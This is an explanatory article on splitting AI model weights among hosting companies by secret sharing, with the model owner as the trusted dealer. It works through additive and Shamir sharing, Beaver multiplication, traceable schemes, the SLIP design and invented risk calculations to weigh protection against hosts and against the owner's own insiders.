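# The Model Owner as Trusted Dealer of Secret-Shared Weights

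## How secret-shared weights work and what a dealer does

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer, and uses the result to pick the next word. There are billions of weights, and together with a fairly short program they make up the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. Secret sharing is a cryptographic method for splitting a number into pieces, called shares, so that enough shares together recover the number but too few reveal nothing about it. If a company splits every weight of its model this way, several other companies can run the model together without any of them having a copy of the weights.

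In secret sharing, the dealer is the party that takes the whole secret, computes the shares and sends them out. It is "trusted" in the technical sense that the scheme offers no protection against it. For an AI model, the obvious dealer is the owner, the company that trained the model and decides where it runs. The hosts are the companies that run the model on their machines, and each would hold one share. People disagree about how useful a split is when the owner deals the shares, and the answer depends largely on whether one worries about the hosts or about people inside the owner company.

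### Why an owner might not want any host to have the model

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of AI services, describes weights as among the most valuable things an AI company has. This is partly because training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, costs a great deal, while a thief gets the result for the price of some storage. A company that serves a model can also refuse requests, log them and close accounts. It loses these controls over a stolen copy and cannot recall it, and whoever runs the copy can retrain the model to drop its refusals. That retraining can cost very little. The review recounts an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, with ten training examples and less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

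In September 2026, three US agencies warned that six China-based firms had run large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The technique was distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Distillation doesn't require access to the weights, so splitting them would do nothing to stop it. The warning is therefore evidence only of a motive to obtain these capabilities.

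Hosts matter because model owners rent much of their computing power, sometimes from competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic took the entire capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. It rents the data centre from SpaceX, which also owns the rival laboratory xAI (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also rents capacity in a second SpaceX supercomputer, Colossus II, and pays $1.25 billion a month for the two until May 2029, according to a SpaceX securities filing quoted by the blogger Willison (2026). The host has even more control on Amazon's Bedrock service, where Amazon deploys each company's models inside its own cloud, in accounts that the company cannot enter (AWS, *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*).

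An owner can encrypt the weights in transit and on the host's disks. But ordinary chips compute on unencrypted numbers, so the host's machines have to decrypt the weights before using them, which leaves a complete, usable copy in memory. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how cloud companies run language models, lists rogue administrators who read weights straight out of memory among the threats, and *CloakLM* (2026) assumes the same exposure on machines that a cloud operator provides. For now, large organisations mostly rely on private clouds, encrypted delivery and legal agreements, according to *CryptoTensors* (2025), a proposal for an encrypted model file. A legal agreement lets the owner sue, but the host still has a complete copy of the weights in memory, which secret sharing would prevent.

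### Splitting one weight by hand

The simplest method is additive sharing, and it is small enough to do on paper. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17, so that the numbers run from 0 to 16 and then start again. Let the weight be 13. (Real weights are fractions. Systems turn them into whole numbers by multiplying by a power of two and rounding, so that 0.8125 times 16 becomes 13.)

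To split the weight 13 into three shares modulo 17, the dealer draws the first two at random and gets 4 and 15. It then computes the third as 13 − 4 − 15 = −6, which is 11 modulo 17, so that the shares add up to the weight. The three hosts receive 4, 15 and 11, one share each. Adding the shares gives 30, which is 13 modulo 17.

Suppose the first two hosts pool their shares. These add up to 19, or 2 modulo 17, so the hosts know that the weight is 2 plus the third share, modulo 17. If the third share is 0, the weight is 2; if it is 1, the weight is 3. Each of the 17 possible third shares gives a different weight, and the two hosts have no reason to favour any of them, so they have learned nothing about the weight. The same is true of the other pairs, 4 and 11, which add up to 15, and 15 and 11, which add up to 9 modulo 17. A faster computer wouldn't help, because two shares don't contain the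 information.

Working systems do the same for every weight, with fresh random numbers each time and a far larger modulus, typically a power of two such as 2^64. Each host ends up with a file of random-looking numbers at least as big as the model.

Additive sharing needs every share to recover the secret, so losing one share loses the weight. Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme lets the dealer choose the threshold, the number of shares needed to recover the secret. The dealer picks a polynomial f of degree t whose constant term is the secret and whose other coefficients are random, and gives host i the value f(i). Any t + 1 hosts can work out f(0), because t + 1 points determine the polynomial, while t hosts learn nothing about the secret. For example, to share the weight 13 with t = 1, the dealer might use f(z) = 13 + 5z modulo 17 and give hosts 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 6 and 11. Any two hosts can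 find the line through their points and compute f(0) = 13. A single host can't rule out any weight, because for every possible weight there is a line that passes through the host's point and has that weight as its value at zero.

### Computing on the shares

Multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of methods that let several parties compute on shares without reconstructing the secret. With MPC, the hosts don't have to reassemble the model for every question, which would defeat much of the purpose of storing it in pieces. The user's input is also split into shares. At the end, each host sends its share of the output to the user, who adds the shares together to get the result.

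Hosts can add two secret-shared numbers without sending each other anything. Each host adds its own shares of the two numbers, and the results are shares of the sum.

Multiplication is harder, and a language model consists largely of multiplications of an input x by a weight w. When x and w are each a sum of three shares, their product contains terms such as the first host's share of x times the second host's share of w, and neither host can compute that alone. The usual way out is a trick that Donald Beaver published in 1991. Beforehand, the hosts receive shares of a random triple (a, b, c), where a and b are random numbers and c = ab. No host knows a, b or c. To multiply, the hosts then take these steps:

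1. Each host subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of w. It sends both differences to the other hosts.
2. The hosts add up what they received. All of them now know two numbers, x − a and w − b.
3. Each host computes its share of c, plus (x − a) times its share of b, plus (w − b) times its share of a. One host also adds (x − a)(w − b).

The results are shares of xw. To see why, write x as a + (x − a) and w as b + (w − b) and multiply out:

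xw = ab + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)

Here is the weight 13 from above multiplied by an input of 5, modulo 17, with the triple a = 7, b = 3, c = 4 (since 21 is 4 modulo 17):

| Value | Host 1 | Host 2 | Host 3 | Total modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 4 | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Input x | 2 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| a | 1 | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| b | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| c = ab | 8 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| x − a, open to all hosts | 1 | 10 | 4 | 15 |
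| w − b, open to all hosts | 11 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Product xw | 12 | 14 | 5 | 14 |

Five times 13 is 65, which is indeed 14 modulo 17.

The hosts open x − a and w − b to each other. In the example, every host sees that w − b is 10. This is harmless as long as b is secret, because every possible weight fits some b. For example, the weight is 13 if b is 3 but 12 if b is 2. Anyone who also knows b can add it to 10 to get the weight. Hiding two different weights behind the same b is also dangerous, because the difference between the opened numbers would equal the difference between the weights. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), a system for running language models between two servers, forbids reuse of its random masks for this reason, so the hosts use up fresh random material with every inference.

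A model also has steps that need comparisons and divisions, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. Under MPC, a comparison takes many more operations and messages than a multiplication.

### Two jobs called "dealer"

In the literature, "dealer" also means the party that supplies the triples. This can be confusing, because supplying triples and splitting the weights are separate jobs.

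The dealer starts with the finished model and splits its weights into shares, once for each version of the model. In *PRICURE* (Jarin, 2021), for example, several model owners, such as hospitals, each train a model on private data and split its parameters among servers, which answer queries using the shares. Each owner is the dealer of its own model and has the whole model before splitting it.

A randomness dealer never needs to see the model's weights. It draws two random numbers, a and b, multiplies them, splits all three numbers into shares and sends the shares to the hosts, repeating this for as long as the model is in use. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys designs in which this dealer is sometimes a trusted third party and in one case the user. Ma and colleagues assume a "conceptual dealer" that prepares the random material, and in their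 default setting the model's weights are public, so no dealer of weights is needed.

Hosts can do without a randomness dealer by producing triples jointly, which takes extra computation and communication, or by using replicated sharing, in which they hold overlapping pieces and multiplication needs no triples. With either method, the owner still starts with the whole model and splits the weights, so a protocol described as having no trusted dealer may well lack only the randomness dealer.

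A randomness dealer is harmless only if it does not collude with any host. It knows b and every host sees w − b, so the dealer and any one host can together recover the weights, no matter how high the threshold is. The owner could deal both the weight shares and the randomness, which would be convenient and would mean the hosts did not rely on a third company.

### The non-collusion assumption

Secret sharing protects the weights only if the number of hosts that pool their shares or are compromised by the same attacker stays below the threshold. This is the non-collusion assumption. Additive sharing among three hosts has a threshold of three, so the weights are safe even if two hosts collude. Shamir's scheme at degree t tolerates up to t colluding hosts.

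Computing on Shamir shares tightens this limit. The product of two polynomials of degree t has degree 2t and takes 2t + 1 points to determine, so the usual protocols need at least 2t + 1 hosts. A majority of the hosts must therefore be honest, which allows for one dishonest host in three or two in five. More efficient protocols can tolerate even fewer. In *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) pack k secrets into one polynomial of degree d to send fewer messages, which reduces the number of corrupt parties their protocol tolerates from d to d − k + 1. Replicated sharing among three hosts fails if any two collude.

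Most of these protocols also assume that the hosts are "semi-honest", meaning that they follow the instructions but may study the data they handle. Protecting against hosts that send false messages is possible but adds overhead.

The protocol cannot check the assumption that the hosts do not collude, because two hosts can compare shares outside it without leaving a trace. Whether the assumption holds depends on the companies involved and who controls them. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), a study of what these methods cost to run, notes that non-collusion is hard to guarantee when all the servers are in one place under a single provider.

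The non-collusion assumption also covers only the hosts, not the dealer. Jarin trusts the servers "not to collude with each other", which is typical. This is reasonable in the textbook setting, where the dealer is splitting its own secret and has no one in-house to hide it from. But an AI company acting as dealer has many employees, and it has the weights before the hosts receive anything.

### What runs today

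No frontier developer has announced that it serves a model from secret-shared weights. Companies that host other developers' frontier models, as Amazon does on Bedrock, run whole copies. Zhou and colleagues find that most tests of cryptographic inference stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model whose standard version has 110 million weights, and that the methods remain orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

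The best recent figures come from Ma and colleagues, who measured 10.6 seconds for one inference on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights. The text was 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and each of the two servers had one graphics chip. An older system took about five minutes per token with a model of similar size, but its hardware and protocol were different, so the gap overstates the improvement from better methods alone.

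The 10.6 seconds exclude the work of preparing the 160 gigabytes of random key material that each inference uses. Someone has to generate and deliver this material in advance, and the servers can use it only once. At $0.02 per gigabyte, the Amazon transfer price that Huang and colleagues use, moving that much data between sites costs $3.20. The weights in this setting are also public by default, so the figure probably understates what a system that hides them would need. Most research of this kind aims to protect the user's prompt. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) lists protecting the model as one of three uses, but less engineering has gone into it. Frontier models also have far more than eight billion weights and write answers thousands of tokens long.

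Distance between the servers slows the computation further, which is a problem because truly independent hosts will often be in different places. Huang and colleagues compared two networks of equal bandwidth, using the same type of protocol to run BERT. They estimated that, once the keys were in place, one input would take 2.3 seconds with a delay of 0.02 milliseconds between the servers, and 34 seconds with a delay of 70 milliseconds, roughly the round trip across a continent. Large batches raise throughput considerably because many users share the same delays, but they don't shorten the wait for any one user.

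Companies that want protection from a host's administrators can use enclaves, which add much less overhead than MPC. An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment, inside a processor or covering a graphics chip, whose contents the machine's administrator should not be able to read. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, of which code the enclave is running. The owner sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only to an enclave whose attestation shows the expected code. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, using an enclave slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, according to figures that Zhou and colleagues cite. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reasonably calls such an overhead negligible beside MPC at five minutes a token.

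With secret sharing, the owner trusts the hosts not to combine their shares, while with an enclave it trusts the chip maker. Researchers have broken enclaves before, for instance through side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing. An enclave also holds a whole copy of the weights, and the owner decides which code may unlock that copy.

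## The argument that an owner-side insider defeats the split

Suppose an AI company uses additive sharing to split its weights among five hosts. A thief who targets the hosts has to break into all five. But the company made the shares from a file containing the complete weights, and a thief who bribes one engineer with access to that file doesn't have to break into any hosts.

The argument has three premises:

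1. The owner computes the shares from the weights, so it has the weights whole when it does so.
2. Secret sharing limits what hosts with too few shares can learn. It doesn't limit the dealer.
3. At least one person or process at the owner can reach a whole copy of the weights, or something that leads to one, and can take it without anyone else's help.

If all three are true, an attacker who controls that person or process gets the weights without any host colluding.

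The formal definition of secrecy shows why adding hosts or raising the threshold doesn't help against an owner-side insider. *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) uses a standard version, in which a scheme is secret if, for any two secrets, someone who sees the shares of any group of hosts one short of the threshold can do no better than chance at telling which secret the dealer split. The dealer can always tell, whatever the threshold or the number of hosts, because the secret is its input.

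Extra hosts slow the computation down. In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) ran an image classifier with about a million weights under MPC, with all the parties on one laptop, so there was no network delay. One classification took 0.47 seconds with two parties and 3.3 seconds with five. An owner worried mainly about its own staff would accept that slowdown and gain nothing from the extra hosts.

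Premise 3 is a claim about how particular companies work, and it could be false. If an owner requires two people to approve every access to the weights, bribing one engineer isn't enough to steal them, although bribing one administrator of the approval system might be. An owner could also delete its complete copies of the weights after the split, though it would then have no complete model to train further. But even an owner that deleted them might keep enough information to undo the split with the help of a single host. There are at least three ways this could happen.

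### Seeds left over from the split

In additive sharing, every share except the last consists of random numbers independent of the weights. The dealer can therefore send a host a seed instead of terabytes of numbers. A seed is a short random value that the host's software expands into a long list of random-looking numbers. Only one host needs to be sent a full-size share, because its numbers have to make the shares add up to the weights.

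For a model with a trillion weights at 8 bytes each, using a seed in place of a full share cuts the size from 8 terabytes to 32 bytes.

Prio, a library for collecting statistics without revealing any one person's data, already does this with smaller secrets. In its source code, published on docs.rs as *prio 0.17.0*, the "leader" server's share is an uncompressed list of numbers, and each "helper" has a seed. In the standard that Prio implements, the IETF's *VDAF* (2026), each client splits its own measurement. The client can safely know the seeds because it already knows the measurement. At an AI company, the seeds could end up with people who should not know the weights.

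Take the weight 13 from the earlier example, with shares 4, 15 and 11 modulo 17. Suppose the owner generated 4 and 15 from seeds and sent 11 to the third host. Someone with both seeds can regenerate 4 and 15, but those two shares alone reveal nothing about the weight. Adding the third host's share gives 30, or 13 modulo 17. The split was supposed to require three dishonest hosts, but someone with the seeds needs only the host that holds the full-size share.

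With Shamir's scheme, someone who knows the dealer's randomness can recover the secret from any one host's share. The randomness in this scheme is the polynomial's non-constant coefficients, which the dealer can also generate from a seed. In the earlier example, the polynomial was 13 + 5z and the second host received 6. Someone who knows the coefficient 5 can compute 6 − 5 × 2 = −4, which equals the secret, 13, modulo 17.

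Two seeds add up to 64 bytes, which could survive unnoticed in a log file or a backup. The thief would still have to get 8 terabytes out of a host, which is more than the model itself takes up at the common two bytes per weight. Nobody would bother with seeds if they could take a whole copy from the owner, so leftover seeds matter when the owner relies on having deleted its whole copies or locked them away.

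The owner can delete the seeds as well, but it can't be sure that nobody copied them first. A better remedy is for the hosts to refresh their shares. Boneh, Partap and Rotem develop this for signing keys in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, where the holders change their shares while the key and the threshold stay the same.

For additive shares, the hosts jointly draw random numbers that add up to zero, and each host adds one of them to its share. If they draw 3, 6 and 8 modulo 17, the shares 4, 15 and 11 become 7, 4 and 2, which still add up to 13. Someone who combines the old seeds with the third host's new share gets 4 + 15 + 2, which is 4 modulo 17, and learns nothing from it. This only works if the third host deletes its old share, including any backups, and the owner doesn't supply the new random numbers.

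### Supplying the random numbers for multiplication

If the owner also acts as the randomness dealer, an insider there can recover the weights more directly, because the owner knows the number b that masks a weight w in Beaver's method. Suppose b = 9 and the hosts open w − b = 4 modulo 17. An insider who knows b and obtains a record of the messages that one host sent and received can add 9 and 4 to get w = 13.

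The insider needs only one host's transcript for this, not any host's share. One question to the model may be enough, because real systems multiply whole matrices at a time. In the matrix protocol of *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), for example, the hosts open the difference between the entire second matrix and its random mask. If that matrix holds a layer's weights, the transcript contains all of them in masked form, and the owner has the masks.

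Papers on MPC usually require that the hosts don't know the triples. For example, *LRD-MPC* (2026), a system for faster inference under MPC, requires that the random matrices "remain unknown to all MPC parties". An owner that only supplies randomness isn't one of the computing parties, so it could unmask the weights without violating this condition.

It could unmask the users' data too. The hosts also open x − a, where x is the input. For comparisons and similar steps, the system of Ma and colleagues opens intermediate values with a random mask added.

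The obvious reply is to let the hosts generate their own triples. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) uses a trusted dealer to supply random material, but notes that a protocol between the two servers could replace the dealer, with more work in the preparation phase. That system has much less work to do because it treats the weights as public. With secret weights, every linear layer would need triples and communication between the servers.

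Researchers have reduced the communication that joint generation requires. *Low-Communication Multiparty Triple Generation for SPDZ from Ring-LPN* (2022) builds on pseudorandom correlation generators. The hosts run a protocol that gives each of them a short seed, which each host then expands into a long supply of triple shares without further communication. No party outside the group of hosts knows the seeds. The method relies on an extra assumption, that a certain kind of noisy equation is hard to solve.

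*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* instead uses protected hardware at the two hosts to jointly draw the triples and compute c = ab internally. The hosts then have to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

A user could also supply the triples, as in one of the designs that Li and colleagues survey. That makes sense for protecting the user's prompt, but it would be a poor choice for protecting weights, because a user who knew b and colluded with someone at one host could extract the model.

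Letting the hosts make the triples does close this route, but the owner still has the weights it started from.

### Holding one of the shares

Some designs make the owner one of the computing parties. In Seo and colleagues' system, several organisations each split their own model among the group and answer queries together. The split is additive, so the other parties can't rebuild a model unless its owner colludes with them.

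That is a good reason to take part if the owner distrusts the other hosts. Taking part is less attractive if the owner distrusts its own staff, because it puts a share inside the company. An insider who can reach the machines that serve the model, but not the company's store of the whole weights, needs one fewer share to reach the threshold. If the owner runs the model with a single partner, that insider needs only the partner's share.

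The risk from an owner-side insider can be much worse if the owner has not deleted the seeds. Suppose the owner keeps the full-size share for itself and sends every other party a seed. An insider who finds that share and a record of the seeds can rebuild the model without access to any other company's systems.

The owner can avoid all this by leaving the computation to other companies. It then loses its veto and has to rely on those companies not to collude.

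### Who leaked a share

A dealer that knows every share also makes it harder to prove who leaked one. Suppose the second host's share turns up for sale and the owner sues the host. The host can reply that the owner computed that share and may have kept a copy, so the leak could have come from the owner's own staff. Comparing the files won't settle the dispute, because any copy the owner kept would be identical to the host's.

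*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) formalized this problem. In its example, a buyer offers each server $100 for its share or a scrambled version of it. Bob, a server operator, realizes he can sell safely because his client could have produced the same data herself and so can't prove anything in court.

Goyal and colleagues want a scheme with two properties. Traceability means that the client can identify a server that sold its share and produce evidence of the sale. Non-imputability means that a dishonest dealer can't fake such evidence against an honest server, even with the help of all the other servers. Shamir's scheme lacks non-imputability because the dealer knows every share in full.

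They solve this by including something in each share that the dealer doesn't know. The dealer and each server run a two-party computation that gives the server some secret random strings. The dealer receives only the output of a one-way function on those strings, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Goyal and colleagues show how to extract one of the strings from a program that a buyer has built from sold shares. An owner that produces such a string in court must have got it from leaked material, since it couldn't have computed the string from what it received as dealer.

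This scheme would be hard to use for a language model. The size of a share grows with the square of the secret's size. The scheme is also non-linear, so hosts can't add shares to get a share of the sum, which standard MPC protocols rely on. For computation, Goyal and colleagues have the client prepare a masked table for every logic gate and split each of its four entries among the servers. An AI model would need an enormous number of gates.

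The scheme of Boneh and colleagues is far more efficient, with shares only twice the size of the secret. It uses Shamir sharing, except that each host's evaluation point is a secret random number instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The owner can find the points of the hosts that leaked by feeding made-up shares into the thieves' program.

For example, suppose the shares lie on the line 13 + 5z modulo 17, where any two shares give the weight. A host with the point 3 and the value 11 sells a program that takes one more share and outputs the weight. The investigator tries two invented shares at the point 1, with the values 0 and 1, and the program outputs 3 and 13, which differ by 10. If the hidden point is x, this difference equals x/(x − 1) modulo 17, which is 10 only when x is 3. So the program contains the share of the host whose point is 3.

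To prevent false accusations, the scheme gives the investigator only a one-way function of each host's point, so the investigator can't name a point without extracting it from a leak. But in the basic version a dealer chooses the points. If the owner is the dealer, its insiders could have seen the points, and the host's defence in court works again. Boneh and colleagues note that a joint protocol could replace the dealer's step. In *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2025), Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead let each host choose an extra part of its share and give the dealer only a commitment to it, a value that fixes the choice without revealing it.

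Baghery and colleagues offer two versions. One has shares twice the size of the secret, but it is safe only if the secret is hard to guess, because it publishes a value that anyone can use to check a guess. It would be unsafe for individual weights, since a 16-bit weight has only 65,536 possible values and a computer can try them all. The other version avoids this problem, but its shares are three times the size of the secret.

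Tracing is also less reliable than it first appeared. Baghery and colleagues point out that the earlier methods based on Shamir's scheme need at least two queries, so a program that destroys itself after one use would defeat them. Boneh and colleagues also have a method, for a different kind of sharing, that needs only one successful query. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that thieves can easily build programs for which all the earlier guarantees fail, and proposes stronger schemes.

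None of these schemes keeps the secret from the dealer. They protect honest hosts from false accusations only if part of each share is hidden from the dealer, and they can usually catch dishonest hosts only if the dealer distributes the shares correctly. *TSS-PV* (Luong, Park and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states this second assumption for its own scheme.

Tracing also can't help once somebody has the complete weights. Boneh and colleagues limit their method to groups of hosts below the threshold, because a larger group could rebuild and sell the secret itself, leaving no share to trace. The same is true of an insider who sells the owner's original file. If the whole model appears on the internet, these methods can't establish whether it came from the hosts or the owner.

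### A weak claim and a strong claim

The dealer argument can support either the weak claim that splitting the weights gives no protection against the owner's insiders or the strong claim that splitting is worthless.

The weak claim needs only the three premises at the start of this section, and it is hard to dispute where they hold. Refreshing the shares, letting hosts make the triples and keeping the owner out of the computation are all worth doing. These measures stop an insider from exploiting what is left over from the split, but not from copying the original weights.

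Verifiable secret sharing doesn't help with this either. It protects hosts from a dishonest dealer who hands out invalid shares by letting them check that their shares are consistent, but a dealer who passes every check still knows the secret.

That leaves two ways to resist the weak claim. One is to create the shares without anyone ever holding the full weights, which would make premise 1 false. The other is to confine the owner's full copies so tightly that no single insider can take one, which would make premise 3 false.

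The strong claim, that the split is worthless, holds only if anyone able to steal a whole copy from a host could steal one from the owner about as easily. Otherwise, the split stops some thefts. A weaker claim is that the split does some good, but the owner would do more good by spending the money on guarding its own copies. That is plausible given how slow MPC is, but it depends on how likely each kind of theft is, which doesn't follow from the definition of a dealer.

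The extra premise is doubtful for at least one kind of thief. A rogue administrator at a hosting company may have no account at the AI company and nobody there to bribe. That administrator can still copy the entire model under ordinary hosting, but can copy only a file of random numbers if the AI company has split the weights.

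## The argument that splitting still protects against the hosts

People who want to split the weights to stop a host's rogue administrator can accept the whole dealer argument. The owner trained the model, so the owner's staff could take the weights before the split. On this view, theft by staff is a separate problem that the owner has to deal with whether or not it splits the weights.

The split is meant to protect the weights from rogue administrators, and also from technicians with physical access to a host's machines, hackers who break in, and governments that can order a host to hand over its disks.

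### Designs that trust one side openly

Some designs start from this reasoning. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) divides a language model between two computers, one secure but expensive and the other cheap but exposed. It assumes that the attacker physically possesses the exposed computer and has full administrator rights on it. It also assumes that the secure computer is "a completely trusted entity", which the attacker can reach only by sending it queries.

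The SLIP team, mostly at Microsoft, pictured the exposed computer as a laptop, phone or local server, and the cloud as the safe place. An owner worried about hosting companies would run the trusted side on its own machines and treat the host as the exposed computer.

SLIP splits weight matrices by importance. It uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called components, in order of size:

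W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component has a size, given by the number σ, and a pattern, given by two lists of numbers, u and v. The trusted side keeps the first k components and the host gets the sum of the rest. The two parts add up to W, as two additive shares would.

Take the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its first component has 4.5 in all four places. The second has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). If k = 1, the trusted side keeps the 4.5s, which make up most of the matrix, and the host gets the small corrections. (A real split has to keep back more than one component. Refael and colleagues show that a host can work out a single missing component from a small number of queries.)

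The trusted side does little computation. With ten components of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it does about 82,000 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix. SLIP also splits only the layers that matter most and gives the host all the others whole.

Refael and colleagues tested whether the host's part is worth stealing, using GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, which are all small by current standards. In some types of layer, removing fewer than ten components from a single block made the model useless, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from around 10 to the thousands. The team then tried to repair damaged versions of Phi-2 by training them for ten passes over a public dataset. This worked better when the trusted side had withheld less, but the versions in which the host held between 92% and 97.5% of the model resisted repair.

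This is encouraging but much weaker than the guarantee of secret sharing. An additive share is random, so no amount of retraining can turn it into a model, whereas SLIP's host has most of the real weights. Refael and colleagues call it a hypothesis that every language model can be split safely this way. Someone who had stolen most of a frontier model would also probably put more effort into recovering the rest than ten passes over a public dataset.

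### Hiding the rest from the host

The host could also learn the missing components by watching the computation. If it sees a layer's inputs and outputs, it can write equations for the weights and, after enough queries, solve them. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper with the formal proofs, prevents this by having the trusted side hide each input with a random mask.

An example with a single weight shows how it works. The weight is 13, modulo 17 as before. The trusted side has kept 9 and given the host 4, and the input to the layer is 5.

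1. In advance, the trusted side draws a random mask, 8, and multiplies it by the host's part: 4 × 8 = 32, which is 15 modulo 17.
2. When the input arrives, the trusted side adds the mask and sends the host 5 + 8 = 13.
3. The host multiplies this by its part and returns 4 × 13 = 52, or 1 modulo 17.
4. The trusted side subtracts the 15 it computed earlier and gets 1 − 15 = −14, or 3. This is the host's part times the true input, since 4 × 5 = 20, or 3 modulo 17.
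5. It adds its own part times the input, 9 × 5 = 45, or 11. The total is 14, which is 13 × 5 modulo 17.

Without the mask, a host that saw 5 go in and 14 come out could work out that the weight was 13, subtract its own 4 and get the secret 9. With a fresh mask each time, the host sees only a random number. Jain and colleagues prove that a semi-honest host learns nothing from these messages beyond what it could learn by querying the model. The proof holds however much computing power the host has, but it assumes that the split itself was safe.

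A dishonest host might return wrong answers, so a second version of the protocol adds a check. The trusted side picks a secret random number, such as 6, and multiplies it in advance by the host's part, 4, to get 24, which is 7 modulo 17. When the host returns 1 for the masked input 13, the trusted side compares 6 × 1 with 7 × 13. Both equal 6 modulo 17, so it accepts the answer. If the host returned 2 instead, the first product would be 12 and the check would fail. A wrong answer passes only if the secret number is 0, which has a 1 in 17 chance. A real system would use a large prime instead of 17 and run several checks per layer, making the chance of missing a wrong answer negligible.

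SLIP avoids the triples and most of the delays of MPC because the host multiplies ordinary numbers at full speed. In a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 with a third of its layers split, the exposed computer took 150 milliseconds, data transfer took 71 milliseconds, and the trusted side took less than one. Only 1.5% of the operations ran on the trusted side.

These figures leave out the preparation. Step 1 multiplies a mask by the host's whole part of the matrix, which is the same multiplication the host does in step 3. Every input needs a fresh mask, so the trusted side does about as much work in advance for the split layers as it saves later. Refael and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation takes a lot of computation.

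They also acknowledge that the trusted side must keep the original matrices to do it. It therefore has both parts of every split layer, so someone who breaks into it gets the most valuable matrices whole, and neither paper claims otherwise. In principle, an owner could avoid having a trusted side during use through obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but reveals nothing about its contents. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate that obfuscating even a 32-bit AND function takes 23.5 minutes and each run of the result takes 77 seconds.

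SLIP therefore gives its owner the protection that defenders of splitting describe. It makes theft from the host much less rewarding but does not affect theft from the owner.

### A calculation with invented numbers

How much this helps depends on how likely each kind of theft is. Nobody has published good estimates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that over some period there is a 2% chance that a thief gets the weights through the owner and a 3% chance that a thief gets whatever a given host has, and that these events are independent.

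If the owner puts whole copies at three hosts, the weights are safe only if nobody succeeds at any of the four companies. The chance of theft is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97³ = 10.6%

With one whole copy at one host, it is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 4.9%

With a three-way additive split, a thief who avoids the owner has to succeed at all three hosts. The chance of that is 0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000, so the total is

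1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.03³) = 2.0%

This is almost exactly the 2% risk from the owner alone. Splitting has removed nearly all of the risk posed by the hosts but none of that posed by the owner. Replicated sharing, where any two of the three hosts can recover the weights, does nearly as well, at 2.3%.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that thefts at different hosts are independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a single attack that compromises all the hosts at once, for example through software that the owner installs at each of them. With splitting, the chance of theft is then 3.0%. That 1% is hundreds of times larger than the chance of three separate break-ins, so it accounts for almost all of the remaining risk from the hosts.

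The owner's figure matters even more. The last column of the table raises it to 20% and leaves out the shared attack.

| Arrangement | Owner 2% | Owner 2%, shared attack 1% | Owner 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole copies at three hosts | 10.6% | 11.5% | 27.0% |
| Whole copy at one host | 4.9% | 5.9% | 22.4% |
| Three-way additive split | 2.0% | 3.0% | 20.0% |

No number of hosts and no threshold can bring the total risk below the owner's own risk. If the owner's risk is 2%, splitting the weights cuts the total by more than half compared with keeping a single whole copy. If the owner's risk is 20%, splitting cuts the total by about a tenth, from 22.4% to 20.0%.

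It is fairer to compare splitting with one whole copy than with three. Three companies with whole copies can each serve a different set of users, while three companies running MPC together serve fewer users than one of them could alone. An owner that needs only one host's capacity can lower the risk from 10.6% to 4.9% by not sending the model to the other two.

The same arithmetic applies to the weaker version of the dealer argument, that the owner would do better to spend the money on guarding its own copies. Suppose an owner with a whole copy at one host can afford either to split the weights or to halve its own risk. If the owner's risk starts at 20%, halving it brings the total risk down to 12.7%, compared with 20.0% from splitting. If the owner's risk starts at 2%, halving it gives a total of 4.0%, compared with 2.0% from splitting. So guarding the owner's copies first is right for an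 owner with poor internal security, but may be wrong for one with very good security.

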